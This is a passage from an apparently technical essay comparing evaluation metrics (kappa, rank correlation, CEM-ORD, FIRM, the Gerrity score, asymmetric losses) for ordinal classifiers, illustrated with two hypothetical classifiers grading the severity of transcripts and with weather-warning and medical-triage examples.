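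Comparing kappas computed with different weights can at least serve as a diagnostic. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, reports that on three-level ordinal scales kappa almost always rises from no weights to linear to quadratic. In one table of patients' recovery, the values are 0.689, 0.735 and 0.788. The same order always holds on longer scales when every error is one step, as with B (0.66, 0.77, 0.87). A's values fall instead (0.86, 0.84, 0.79), because its distant errors are too common relative to its close ones. A reader could tell from the three kappas alone that something is wrong with A. Warrens also cautions against using the same guidelines to judge whether different versions of kappa are "good".

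Kappa can also be very low when nearly all the grades are close. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of quality ratings agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. Both weighted kappas were −0.11 because almost all the ratings had the same value, which made chance agreement very high.

### Rank correlation

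Rank correlations measure how well the classifier puts items in the right order. Spearman's coefficient converts both sets of grades to ranks, with tied items sharing an average rank, and correlates them. Kendall's tau-b compares items in pairs, adding one for each pair in the right order and subtracting one for each pair in the wrong order, then divides the total by a number that depends on the ties.

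A scores higher than B on both metrics, with 0.87 to 0.82 on Spearman and 0.86 to 0.81 on tau-b, even though B puts more pairs of transcripts in the right order. Of the 92,700 pairs with different true levels, B orders 97% correctly and A only 86%. But tau-b also lowers the score when a classifier gives different grades to transcripts at the same true level. B's 50 false alarms do this to 42,500 pairs of benign transcripts, while A's ten do it to 8,900.

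Another weakness of rank correlation for safety work is that it doesn't measure whether the grades themselves are correct. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three items whose true grades are high, low and very low. A system that grades them very high, high and low has ranked them perfectly but got every grade wrong. Action thresholds apply to grades, so a system can rank items perfectly and still put some on the wrong side of the threshold.

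### CEM-ORD

Amigó and colleagues designed their closeness evaluation measure for ordinal scales, CEM-ORD, to work without numbering the levels. It treats two levels as close if few items lie between them. In their example, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are practically opposites if reviewers of scientific papers rarely choose anything more extreme, but close together if most reviewers take a strong stance.

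Each grade earns credit according to this closeness:

Credit = −log₂( (half the items truly at the assigned level + all items at the levels from there to the true level, including the true level) / (total number of items) )

The score is the total credit divided by the credit for perfect grades. If a classifier grades a critical transcript 0, its credit depends on half of the 900 benign transcripts plus the 60, 30 and 10 at the other levels. These add up to 550 of the 1,000 transcripts, which gives a credit of 0.86. The credit for a correct grade depends on only half of the ten critical transcripts, so it is 7.64. The table shows how much credit the classifiers lose for each kind of error.

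| Error | Credit lost per transcript | Lost by A | Lost by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign graded 1 | 1.05 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| Level 1 graded 0 | 4.09 | 20.4 | 0 |
| Level 1 graded 2 | 1.32 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Level 2 graded 1 | 2.00 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Level 2 graded 3 | 1.22 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Critical graded 2 | 2.32 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Critical graded 0 | 6.78 | 54.3 | 0 |
| Total | | 91.2 | 91.4 |

Perfect grades would total 1,598.5, so both classifiers score 0.943. B makes many errors with small penalties and A makes a few with large penalties, but the total penalties happen to be almost equal.

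### Three properties for an ordinal metric

Amigó and colleagues argue that a metric for ordered labels should have three properties:

- Ordinal invariance: renumbering the levels without changing their order leaves the score unchanged. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 for items truly at 1, 2 and 3 should score the same as grades of 11, 24 and 24 for items at 11, 24 and 39.
- Ordinal monotonicity: moving a grade closer to the true level improves the score. If the true levels are 3, 4 and 5, then grades of 2, 3 and 4 should beat grades of 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy is zero for both.
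- Imbalance: an error on an item from a small class costs more than the same kind of error on an item from a large class.

They classify the metrics as follows:

| Metric | Invariance | Monotonicity | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, within-one accuracy | Yes | No | No |
| MAE, MSE | No | Yes | No |
| Macro-averaged MAE | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted kappa | No | Depends on weights | Depends on weights |
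| Spearman, Kendall's tau-b | Yes | No | Yes |
| CEM-ORD | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CEM-ORD has all three as long as every level contains at least one item.

Weighted kappa calls for even more caution, because with quadratic weights it can fall when a grade moves closer to the true level. Suppose nine transcripts are benign and one is level 1. A classifier grades eight of the benign transcripts 0, but grades the ninth and the level-1 transcript 3. Its quadratic kappa is 0.27. If it instead grades the level-1 transcript 2, its kappa falls to 0.23, because the disagreement expected by chance shrinks proportionally more than the observed disagreement.

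The imbalance property is also debatable for safety. It guards well against programs that give every item the most common grade, but it assumes that errors on rare items matter more.

### Can a metric assume distances between levels?

Amigó and colleagues, citing Stevens, argue that MAE, MSE and weighted kappa are wrong in principle for ordinal scales because they rely on distances that the scale doesn't define. Some researchers who assume equal distances between grades acknowledge this problem. For example, Beckham and Pal (2016), in *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification*, trained a neural network to grade eye disease in five stages and list the assumption as a weakness of their method.

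Sakai doesn't regard equal distances as a practical problem, since anyone who objects to the weights in kappa can replace them. That seems right, but it only helps if people replace them. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework*, argue that the steps on five-point rating scales are unequal. They then follow Sakai's recommendation and evaluate LLM judges with linear kappa, whose weights make every step equal.

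The step sizes between severity levels don't affect whether A or B has the lower MAE. If the steps from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 have sizes a, b and c, A's errors add up to 23a + 11b + 8c and B's to 50a + 15b + 13c, so A has the lower MAE for any positive step sizes. With macro-averaging, B has the lower MAE, again for any positive step sizes. People who agreed on the true distances between the severity levels could therefore still disagree about which classifier is better, because they could disagree about whether to macro-average.

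Experiments comparing the metrics haven't settled the matter either. Amigó and colleagues tested how well each metric reflects improvements that show up in all three reference metrics: accuracy, Kendall's coefficient and mutual information, which measures how much the grades reveal about the true levels. On six real datasets, CEM-ORD did best on four and came within 0.01 of the best on the other two. Within-one accuracy did badly, with a correlation of −0.19 on one dataset. Sakai objects that choosing different reference metrics could change the result.

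Sakai instead tested whether metrics rank systems consistently. Sakai split the topics from the 2016 and 2017 tweet contests in half at random 1,000 times and compared the system rankings from the two halves. On the 2016 data, linear kappa had the highest average rank correlation, at 0.976. CEM-ORD had 0.806, and only accuracy was lower. CEM-ORD did better on the 2017 data (0.871, against 0.910 for the best metric), but it was among the worst at finding statistically significant differences between systems.

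Sakai recommends linear kappa, or the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha when the comparison includes programs that always give the same grade. Alpha also corrects agreement for chance. It pools the true and assigned labels and bases the distance between two levels on how many labels lie between them. A has an alpha of 0.87 and B has 0.79, so A scores higher on both recommended metrics. Sakai's tests show which metrics give stable rankings, but a stable ranking can still put the classifier that misses critical transcripts first.

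### Why the metrics disagree about A and B

Most of the disagreement comes from how heavily each metric penalizes a critical transcript graded 0. The last column below gives that penalty as a multiple of the penalty for a benign transcript graded 1. For kappa and alpha, this multiple covers only the observed errors, before the correction for chance.

| Metric | A | B | Better score | Price of a critical transcript graded 0 |
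|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.87 | 0.79 | A | About 1.3 |
| MAE | 0.042 | 0.078 | A | 3 |
| Linear kappa | 0.84 | 0.77 | A | 3 |
| CEM-ORD | 0.943 | 0.943 | Tie | 6.5 |
| MSE | 0.090 | 0.078 | B | 9 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.79 | 0.87 | B | 9 |
| Macro-averaged MAE | 0.65 | 0.23 | B | 270 |

A wins when the penalty is low, and B wins when it is high. The other penalties and the corrections for chance also affect the result, but the pattern is clear. Alpha's penalty is so low because nearly all the labels are 0. Few labels lie between levels 1 and 3, so under alpha the two levels are almost equally far from 0.

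The penalties built into each metric also affect which grades a classifier should give. Suppose a transcript is either benign or critical. To minimise expected MAE, the classifier should grade it above 0 only if the chance that it is critical is over 50%. For MSE the cutoff is one in six, or about 17%. Under the invented penalty matrix it was about 1%. A developer who tunes a classifier to minimise MAE is therefore training it to grade transcripts as benign even when they have a 40% chance of being critical.

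### One step up and one step down

For an item at a given true level, MAE and macro-averaged MAE penalize a grade one step too high and a grade one step too low equally. The usual weights in kappa are also symmetric. Suppose B gave a 0 instead of a 2 to the 15 level-1 transcripts that it over-grades. All 15 would become misses, but B's MAE would still be 0.078, its macro-averaged MAE 0.23 and its within-one accuracy 100%. Quadratic kappa would fall from 0.871 to 0.859, but only because B would use high grades less often, which lowers the disagreement expected by chance. Under the invented penalty matrix, B's total penalty would rise from 81 to 141.

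Warrens describes a set of weights for three-level scales that start with an "absence" level, such as no disability, moderate disability and severe disability. Confusing no disability with moderate disability carries a penalty of 2, while confusing moderate with severe carries a penalty of only 1. This is closer to what a safety team needs, since benign is also an absence level. But the weights are the same in both directions, so a false alarm at level 1 gets the same penalty as a miss at level 1. With levels 2 and 3 merged to fit the scheme, A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.78.

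Signed bias, the average of assigned level minus true level, is a simple supplement. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports it alongside quadratic kappa and MAE to show whether the machine marks lower or higher than human examiners. A's bias is −0.022 and B's is +0.072, so A under-grades on average and B over-grades. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out. With 22 more false alarms, A's bias would be zero even though the eight critical transcripts would still be unread.

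CEM-ORD does treat the two directions differently. If B's 15 over-graded transcripts became misses, its score would drop from 0.943 to 0.917. But the difference comes from how many items are at each level, and misses are penalized more here, as they should be, only because most of the transcripts are benign. Suppose a team tests the classifiers mainly on attacks, with 10 benign transcripts, 30 at level 1, 60 at level 2 and 900 critical ones. A critical transcript graded 0 then loses 1.14 in credit, and a benign transcript graded 3 loses 6.78. The false alarm now loses about six times as much credit as the miss, even though the transcripts' content and potential harm haven't changed.

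Weighted kappa can account for the direction of an error if the team supplies its own weights. Cohen's method allows a separate weight for every cell. With the invented penalty matrix as weights, A's kappa is 0.54 and B's is 0.96. A team that has such a matrix may not need kappa. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for medical image analysis, compares weighted kappa with expected cost, the average penalty per item. Expected cost has the advantage that the best decision rule follows directly from the penalties, as in Elkan's method.

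## Scores that charge more for under-grading

A penalty matrix for four levels needs twelve numbers. Weather services have a similar problem with tiered warnings, where failing to warn of a storm is usually worse than warning needlessly. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022) propose the Fixed Risk Multicategory (FIRM) score for such warnings in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. FIRM uses one weight for each boundary between neighbouring levels, plus one number that sets the ratio between the penalties for the two directions of error, so a four-level scale, which has three boundaries, needs only four numbers.

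### Building the FIRM matrix

On the scale for classifiers A and B, boundary 1 lies between levels 0 and 1, boundary 2 between levels 1 and 2, and boundary 3 between levels 2 and 3. Each has a weight w for how important it is to put an item on the correct side. The remaining number, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1 and applies to every boundary:

- If the true level is above the boundary and the assigned level is below it, the penalty is α × w.
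- If the true level is below the boundary and the assigned level is above it, the penalty is (1 − α) × w.
- If both are on the same side, there is no penalty.

The penalty for a grade is the sum over all the boundaries. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 and an α of 0.9, a critical transcript graded 1 is on the wrong side of boundaries 2 and 3, so it costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.4. A benign transcript graded 2 is on the wrong side of boundaries 1 and 2, and costs 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. The full matrix is:

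| True level | Assigned 0 | Assigned 1 | Assigned 2 | Assigned 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 (critical) | 6.3 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0 |

The FIRM score penalizes under-grading across any boundary α / (1 − α) times as heavily as over-grading across it, which is 9 times as heavily here. With α at 0.5 and every weight at 1, the score is half the mean absolute error.

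Taggart and colleagues justify the two penalties with a simple economic model. If an action costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10, acting needlessly wastes 1, while failing to act when necessary costs 9 more than acting would have. On a scale with several levels, each boundary represents a further action, such as a human review at level 1 and a call to an emergency team at level 3.

### The rule that FIRM rewards

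A classifier minimizes its expected penalty by choosing the highest level for which the chance of that level or worse exceeds 1 − α. When α is 0.9, the cutoff is 10%.

Suppose a transcript has an 80% chance of being benign, 4% of being level 1, 4% of being level 2 and 12% of being critical. The chance of level 1 or worse is 20%, of level 2 or worse 16%, and of level 3 12%. All three exceed 10%, so the rule gives grade 3. Calculating the expected penalties with Elkan's method confirms this:

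- Grade 0 costs 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 2.7 + 0.12 × 6.3 = 0.90.
- Grade 1 costs 0.80 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 1.8 + 0.12 × 5.4 = 0.80.
- Grade 2 costs 0.80 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 3.6 = 0.68.
- Grade 3 costs 0.80 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.60.

The critical grade has the lowest expected penalty even though the transcript is most likely benign.

A score is consistent with a rule if following the rule gives the best expected score. FIRM is consistent because each boundary works like a yes-or-no decision. The penalty is (1 − α) × w for a false alarm and α × w for a miss, so the earlier cutoff of F / (F + M) is 1 − α. The weight w cancels out, so the cutoff is the same at every boundary.

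One grade can be on the lower-penalty side of every boundary at once. Anything at level 3 is also at level 2 or worse, so the chance of being above a boundary never rises as we move up the scale. If crossing boundary 3 reduces the expected penalty, then so does crossing boundaries 1 and 2. In the example, crossing the three boundaries in turn reduces it by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08.

The weights therefore matter only when comparing classifiers, because they determine how much each kind of mistake adds to the total. They don't affect which grade a classifier should give.

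### A and B under FIRM

The table shows how many of the 1,000 test transcripts each classifier put on the wrong side of each boundary. A critical transcript graded 0 counts toward all three rows.

| Boundary | A, too low | A, too high | B, too low | B, too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weight 1) | 13 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 (weight 2) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 (weight 4) | 8 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

With α at 0.9, A's penalties total 61.3, an average of 0.061 per transcript, and B's total 22.8, an average of 0.023. Under-grading accounts for 98% of A's penalty and 47% of B's.

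B has a lower penalty than A at every boundary. Before weighting, the penalties are 12.7 for A and 5.0 for B at boundary 1, 9.9 and 1.5 at boundary 2, and 7.2 and 3.7 at boundary 3. So no choice of positive weights could put A ahead. The same is true whenever under-grading is penalized more than about 3.1 times as heavily as over-grading, the break-even ratio from the yes-or-no comparison.

FIRM's weights can make one boundary more important than another, but they can't add an extra penalty for leaving a severe case unread, which is a limitation that matters for safety teams. A critical transcript graded 2 gets a penalty of 3.6, four times the 0.9 for a level-1 transcript graded 0, even though a human reads the first transcript and nobody reads the second.

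### Two rainfall forecasts with nearly the same score

Taggart and colleagues tried FIRM on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They compared the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's automated forecast with its hand-adjusted official one. Their hypothetical warning service had thresholds at 50 mm (heavy rain, weight 1) and 100 mm (very heavy rain, weight 4). With α at 0.75, FIRM penalized under-forecasting three times as heavily as over-forecasting.

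The penalties below come from the published counts for 78,713 forecasts made a day ahead.

| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Very heavy rain fell with no warning | 37 | 13 |
| Very heavy rain warning, but 50 mm or less fell | 6 | 80 |
| Penalty from under-forecasting | 483 | 281 |
| Penalty from over-forecasting | 72 | 287 |
| Total penalty | 555 | 567 |
| Share from under-forecasting | 87% | 49% |

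The two forecasts' total penalties differ by about 2%, which is not statistically significant, but publishing only the totals would hide a difference in how the forecasts fail. Misses, which Taggart and colleagues define as any forecast below the category that occurred, make up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official forecast's.

The forecasts also needed opposite corrections. The service was supposed to warn when the chance of passing a threshold exceeded 25%. The official forecast scored best when it warned only if its own stated probability exceeded 34%, which improved its score by 7%. The automated forecast scored best with a cutoff of 16%, which improved its score by 3%. After both corrections, the official forecast was slightly better.

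The official forecast overestimated the chance of heavy rain even though its penalty was split almost evenly, at 49%. Taggart and colleagues also show that a perfectly calibrated system can produce unequal numbers of misses and false alarms even when the two carry the same penalty. If the event is rare and the system warns above a 50% chance, misses will usually outnumber false alarms. A safety team should therefore try different cutoffs to find the one with the lowest total penalty, rather than adjust its classifier to make the two halves equal.

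### Weights and near misses

Taggart and colleagues recommend larger weights for higher boundaries, because mistakes there usually do more harm and fewer cases reveal them. With equal weights, a system that grades mild cases well and extreme ones poorly would usually still score well. If nobody can estimate the harm, they suggest weighting each boundary by 1 divided by the share of cases above it.

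In the running example, 10% of transcripts are above boundary 1, 4% above boundary 2 and 1% above boundary 3. The weights would be 10, 25 and 100, or 1, 2.5 and 10 after dividing by the first. A would then score 0.109 and B 0.046.

Like macro-averaged MAE, these weights depend on how many critical items the test set contains. With 90 more critical transcripts, the weights would become 1, 1.5 and 1.9, and the top boundary would lose most of its extra weight. Taggart and colleagues take the shares from a fixed historical period. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be a sample of live traffic chosen before the test.

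FIRM can also reduce the penalty for near misses. If a service warns at 100 mm and 104 mm falls on a place with no warning, a discount distance of 10 mm reduces the penalty to four-tenths of the full amount. Errors of 10 mm or more get the full penalty. The same discount applies to false alarms.

The discount changes which forecast is best, because the size of a possible error matters as well as its probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, the amount if it rains is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 mm, and α is 0.75. Without a discount, the best forecast is the category that contains about 4 mm. If the penalty grows with distance without limit, the best forecast is the category that contains about 12 mm. A service with a warning threshold of 10 mm would warn only in the second case.

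This is harder to apply to a severity scale, because the distance between level 2 and level 3 has no unit like millimetres. A team could average several annotators' ratings, but would have to assume that the levels are equally spaced. The basic FIRM rule uses only the order of the levels.

### A separate ratio for each level

A single α means that under-grading is, say, nine times as bad as over-grading at every boundary. That may not be realistic, because a team might want a reviewer to read anything with at least a 10% chance of mild harm but want the emergency team called for anything with at least a 2% chance of critical harm.

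Taggart and colleagues advised public warning services against varying α between boundaries, partly because the best grade can then skip a level. In their example, the middle of three categories has a 68% chance and the outer two have 16% each. If α is 0.1 at the lower boundary and 0.9 at the upper one, the expected penalty is 0.228 for choosing either outer category and 0.288 for choosing the middle one, so the most likely category is the worst choice.

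Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, avoid this problem by scoring a separate judgment for each severity threshold. Their example is a flood warning service for an invented town, with ratios and weights taken from an imagined consultation with residents.

| River height | Consequence | Miss : false alarm | Warn at | Weight | Penalty for a false alarm | Penalty for a miss |
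|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 m | Causeway floods | 1 : 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Over 4 m | School closes | 3 : 1 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Over 6 m | Levee breaks, a third of the town is cut off | 4 : 1 | 20% | 10 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

The forecaster decides whether the probability for each height reaches its cutoff, and the service issues the highest warning triggered. In the full version, the forecaster places each severity in one of several probability bands, and a grid of severities and bands gives the warning colour. The score is a weighted sum over the cutoffs in the grid. The score at each cutoff is consistent for the same reason as at a FIRM boundary, and a sum of consistent scores is also consistent.

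Each category has to mean "this level or worse". Taggart and Wilke compare a forecast that gives moderate, severe and extreme outcomes a 9% chance each with one that gives a moderate outcome 11% and the others zero. If a warning requires at least a 10% chance of one exact level, only the second forecast triggers it, although the first has a 27% chance of at least moderate harm. A safety classifier that reports a probability for each exact level has the same problem unless the team adds up the probabilities from the most severe level down.

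Taggart and Wilke also want services to set the weights before any evaluation and tell forecasters what they are. In their case study of rainfall from Tropical Cyclone Jasper in 2023, one forecast model scored better than a policy of never warning under one set of weights and worse under the others.

### How to game a directional score

FIRM discourages over-grading beyond what the chosen ratio justifies. Taggart and Wilke tested their own version of the score on a million simulated forecasts of extreme heat. A forecaster who followed the rule scored better than two others with the same information, one who warned too readily and one who warned too reluctantly. Those two still scored better than a forecaster who followed the rule with poorer information.

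Some upward shifts are legitimate. *The FIxed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) Score*, a tutorial for the open-source Python package `scores`, compares two simulated wind forecasts, one unbiased and one that adds 5% to every wind speed. With α at 0.7, the higher forecast has more false alarms but a lower average penalty (0.076 against 0.085). The service wanted a warning at a 30% chance, so the unbiased forecast led to too few warnings.

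The trouble starts when the ratio is very high. A program that grades every transcript critical never under-grades anything. On the 1,000 test transcripts, with weights of 1, 2 and 4, the boundaries it wrongly crosses have a total weight of 6,780. For A, the total is 10 for over-grading and 67 for under-grading. If under-grading costs r times as much as over-grading, the program beats A when:

6,780 < 10 + 67r

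This happens once r is above about 101, or α is above 0.99. To beat B, the program needs a ratio of 555.

If under-grading really were 101 times as bad, preferring the program to A would be correct. But a team might pick 150 to be safe, without checking whether it has enough reviewers to read everything. The emergency team would also get 1,000 critical alerts, with nothing to show which ten are real.

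The trick is easier when a large share of the test set is harmful. If only 0.1% of transcripts were harmful and A's error rates at each level stayed the same, the program would need a ratio of about 10,400 to beat A. Reporting the scores of "always critical" and "always benign" next to the classifier's would reveal the problem. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) includes such a benchmark, an imaginary heatwave service that never issues a severe or extreme forecast.

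Measures that count errors in only one direction are much easier to game. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tests how well LLMs decide whether patients at Nigerian clinics need urgent referral. Its "lenient sensitivity" is the share of urgent cases that the model does not put in the lowest category. A model that referred every patient immediately would score 100% on this measure. Its accuracy would be 50%, because 100 of the 200 test cases are urgent. The benchmark's separate measure for non-urgent patients would expose this strategy, because the model would score zero on it.

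Partial credit for over-grading creates a similar loophole. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (Sviridov, Oskin et al., 2026) used an LLM to repeatedly rewrite programs for emergency-room triage and kept the ones that scored well. Part of the score was "range accuracy", which counts a grade as correct if it is right or one level too urgent. On the running example, B's range accuracy would be 99.7% and A's 98.4%, but a program that gave every transcript a 1 would get 96%.

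One of the evolved programs under-triaged 15.8% of held-out patients, compared with 21.6% for the program with the best overall score, but its exact accuracy was lower, at 53.5% against 62.0%. On outside data it classified every patient as an emergency, because one of its rules treated a missing blood pressure reading as zero. This programming flaw was unintentional, but a score that penalises over-triage lightly makes such flaws easier to overlook. Sviridov and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may favour systems that trade specificity for safety.

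Setting separate targets for the two directions of error doesn't solve the problem either. The Bureau of Meteorology wants its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events each year, with no more than 40% of warnings being false. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster with plenty of catches but too many false alarms near the end of a year could best meet these targets by warning only when fire danger was nearly certain. A safety team with annual targets for recall and precision would have the same incentive.

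Publishing both error rates is still useful. In *AcuityBench* (2026), another test of medical urgency, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest under-triage rate but a relatively high over-triage rate, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate but under-triaged more patients. The two rates alone don't show whether one model recognises urgency better or is just more cautious. Choosing between the models requires deciding how many times worse under-triage is than over-triage.

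### Why equitable scores invite over-warning

Meteorologists use equitable scores to avoid rewarding constant grading. These scores give every constant forecast the same expected score, so "always critical" does no better than "always benign". The Gerrity score, from 1992, is a popular example for ordered categories. It gives 1 to perfect forecasts and 0 to constant ones.

Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, prove that the Gerrity score is equivalent to adding up penalties at each boundary, much like FIRM. The difference is that the frequencies of the levels determine the penalties. With N levels, they are:

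Under-grading across a boundary = 1 / ((N − 1) × share of items above it)

Over-grading across a boundary = 1 / ((N − 1) × share of items below it)

For the running example, this gives:

| Boundary | Share above | Under-grading penalty | Over-grading penalty | Go above it when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.33 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.33 | 0.35 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 33.33 | 0.34 | 1% |

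The Gerrity score is 0.59 for A and 0.87 for B, so in this case it ranks the classifier that catches the critical transcripts higher. But it also rewards a strange policy of grading a transcript above a boundary whenever its probability of being above that boundary exceeds the share of test transcripts above it. A transcript with an 89% chance of being benign, 6% of being level 1, 3.9% of being level 2 and 1.1% of being critical is barely more suspicious than the average transcript in the test, yet grading it critical gives the best expected score.

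For rare events, this leads to many false alarms. Taggart and colleagues caution that if an event happens less than 1% of the time, forecasters can improve their scores by warning whenever the chance passes 1%, even if the public stops trusting the warnings. The score treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm only because the event is rare, not because anyone chose that ratio.

Even with the same probabilities, the best grade also depends on how common each category is. Taggart and Loveday give the example of a rainfall forecast with a 40% chance of dry weather, 50% of light rain and 10% of heavy rain. The best forecast is "dry" in a wet climate where 30% of days are dry, "light" where half are dry, and "heavy" where 80% are dry.

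Like CEM-ORD, the Gerrity score can have the opposite effect and encourage under-grading when the test set is mostly attacks. If 90% of the transcripts are critical, a classifier scores best by giving the top grade only when the chance that a transcript is critical exceeds 90%.

### Asymmetric scores for probabilities

Scores can also penalize underestimates more heavily when a system reports probabilities instead of grades. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a family of scores with a parameter that controls this asymmetry. When the parameter is above 1.5, an estimate that is too low by some factor receives a larger penalty than one that is too high by the same factor, and the gap widens as the factor grows. With the parameter at 2, the paper's formulas give a tenfold underestimate about 4.8 times the penalty of a tenfold overestimate. Acting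 on the probabilities still requires someone to choose a cutoff.

### Training against under-grading

Developers can also account for the direction of errors during training. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct level. For a critical item, the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to level 2 or level 0.

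Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, change this with a loss called ordinal cross-entropy:

Loss = −c(true) × log(p(true)) − sum over wrong levels i of c(i) × log(1 − p(i))

Here p is the probability the network gives to a level, and c comes from a cost matrix. They tested it on 3,662 images of retinas, graded from 0 (no diabetic eye disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The costs were 4, 6, 8 and 10 for overestimating the disease by one, two, three and four levels, and 8, 12, 16 and 20 for underestimating it by the same amounts. For training, they divided these costs by 20 and set c to 1 for the correct level.

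They don't give the underestimation rate as a number, but it is possible to work out how much underestimates contributed to the average cost. Every underestimate costs twice as much as an overestimate of the same size, so:

Cost from underestimates = 2 × (average cost − 2 × (error rate + mean absolute error))

The table applies this formula to the published results for three image-recognition networks.

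| Network | Average cost, ordinary loss | Average cost, ordinal loss | From underestimates, ordinary loss | From underestimates, ordinal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.883 | 1.755 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.900 | 1.860 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| VGG19 | 2.068 | 2.054 | 1.65 | 1.60 |

The cost from underestimates fell by about 10%, 5% and 3%. For DenseNet121, Dvora and colleagues also show in a chart that underestimates were fewer and smaller with asymmetric costs than with symmetric ones. The effect is in the intended direction but modest, and all of the evidence comes from one dataset.

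It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires an asymmetric loss. On DenseNet121, a method that gives neighbouring levels some credit during training, but treats overestimates and underestimates alike, had a slightly lower average cost (1.742) than the ordinal loss. By the same formula, its cost from underestimates was 1.40. The ordinal loss beat that method on the other two networks.

Changing the penalties can backfire. When Dvora and colleagues halved the penalties for overestimates in an older ordinal loss, VGG19 reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 72.6% with the symmetric version, and underestimates accounted for about 92% of the error cost. Developers therefore need to measure the errors in each direction after training.

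A loss may be called "asymmetric" for reasons unrelated to under-grading. *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss* (2026) is designed to stop networks from defaulting to grades in the middle of the scale. Its asymmetric variant adds a penalty for probability placed between the true level and the middle, but not for probability placed beyond the middle. For a critical transcript, the extra penalty would apply to the middle grades and not to the benign one, which is the opposite of what a safety team would want.

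Dvora and colleagues used the asymmetric costs to evaluate the networks trained with the ordinary loss, but not to choose those networks' grades. They therefore did not test Elkan's approach of applying the costs after ordinary training, which lets a team that revises the costs update the grades without retraining the classifier.

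## Weighting a miss differently from a misgrade

The scores so far add up errors step by step along the severity scale. For classifiers A and B, the step across the action threshold differs from the others because it determines whether a reviewer opens the transcript. A reviewer opens a critical transcript graded 2 and corrects the grade, but nobody opens one graded 0, so nobody finds the mistake. FIRM has no extra penalty for leaving a severe case unread.

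The problem is the same when the reviewer is another classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a system for Claude, the company's LLM. A probe on Claude's internal activations, which takes very little compute, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The second classifier can clear exchanges that the probe flagged, but it never receives the ones the probe missed. If the probe flags 90% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier recognizes 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Improving the second classifier could never raise that above 90%.

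### Detection first, then severity

One way to separate the two kinds of error is to score them in two stages. The first stage uses ordinary recall to score detection (whether the classifier flagged a harmful item at all). The second scores severity given detection (whether a flagged harmful item got the right level).

Severity accuracy = (flagged harmful items at the right level) / (flagged harmful items)

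Multiplying the two gives the share of all harmful items that the classifier both flagged and graded correctly.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection recall, all harmful transcripts | 87% | 100% |
| Severity accuracy | 97% | 72% |
| Product | 84% | 72% |
| Detection recall, critical transcripts | 20% | 100% |
| Severity accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Product | 20% | 70% |

Across all harmful transcripts, the product favors A, because a transcript that nobody reads and one that a reviewer reads under the wrong grade both count as zero. The product also doesn't show which stage failed. A classifier that finds half of the harmful items and grades 90% of those correctly scores 45%, and so does one that finds 90% and grades half of those correctly. The first needs better detection, while the second may only need clearer definitions of the levels.

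One weakness of severity accuracy is that it scores each classifier only on the transcripts that classifier flagged. A's perfect score on critical transcripts comes from the two it found. The eight it missed don't count against it, and they may well be the hardest to grade. A fairer comparison would use only the transcripts that both classifiers flagged. Detection recall also has a weakness, since a program that flags everything scores 100%, so a team should always report the false-positive rate beside it (1.1% for A and 5.6% for B).

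Detection is often much easier than grading. In *Seeing Seizures*, Das, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks on 24,131 clips of 20 rats, using either video or EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. One video network scored 0.968 at telling seizures from normal behavior, and one EEG network scored 0.974. The scores fell to 0.657 and 0.560 when the networks had to sort clips into "no seizure" and four stages of severity, and to 0.475 and 0.404 when they did this for rats not seen in training. Part of the drop comes from the metric, since the most severe stage has 193 clips but makes up a fifth of the five-class average. A reader who saw only the 0.657 might conclude that the video network often misses seizures, when most of its errors are in grading their severity.

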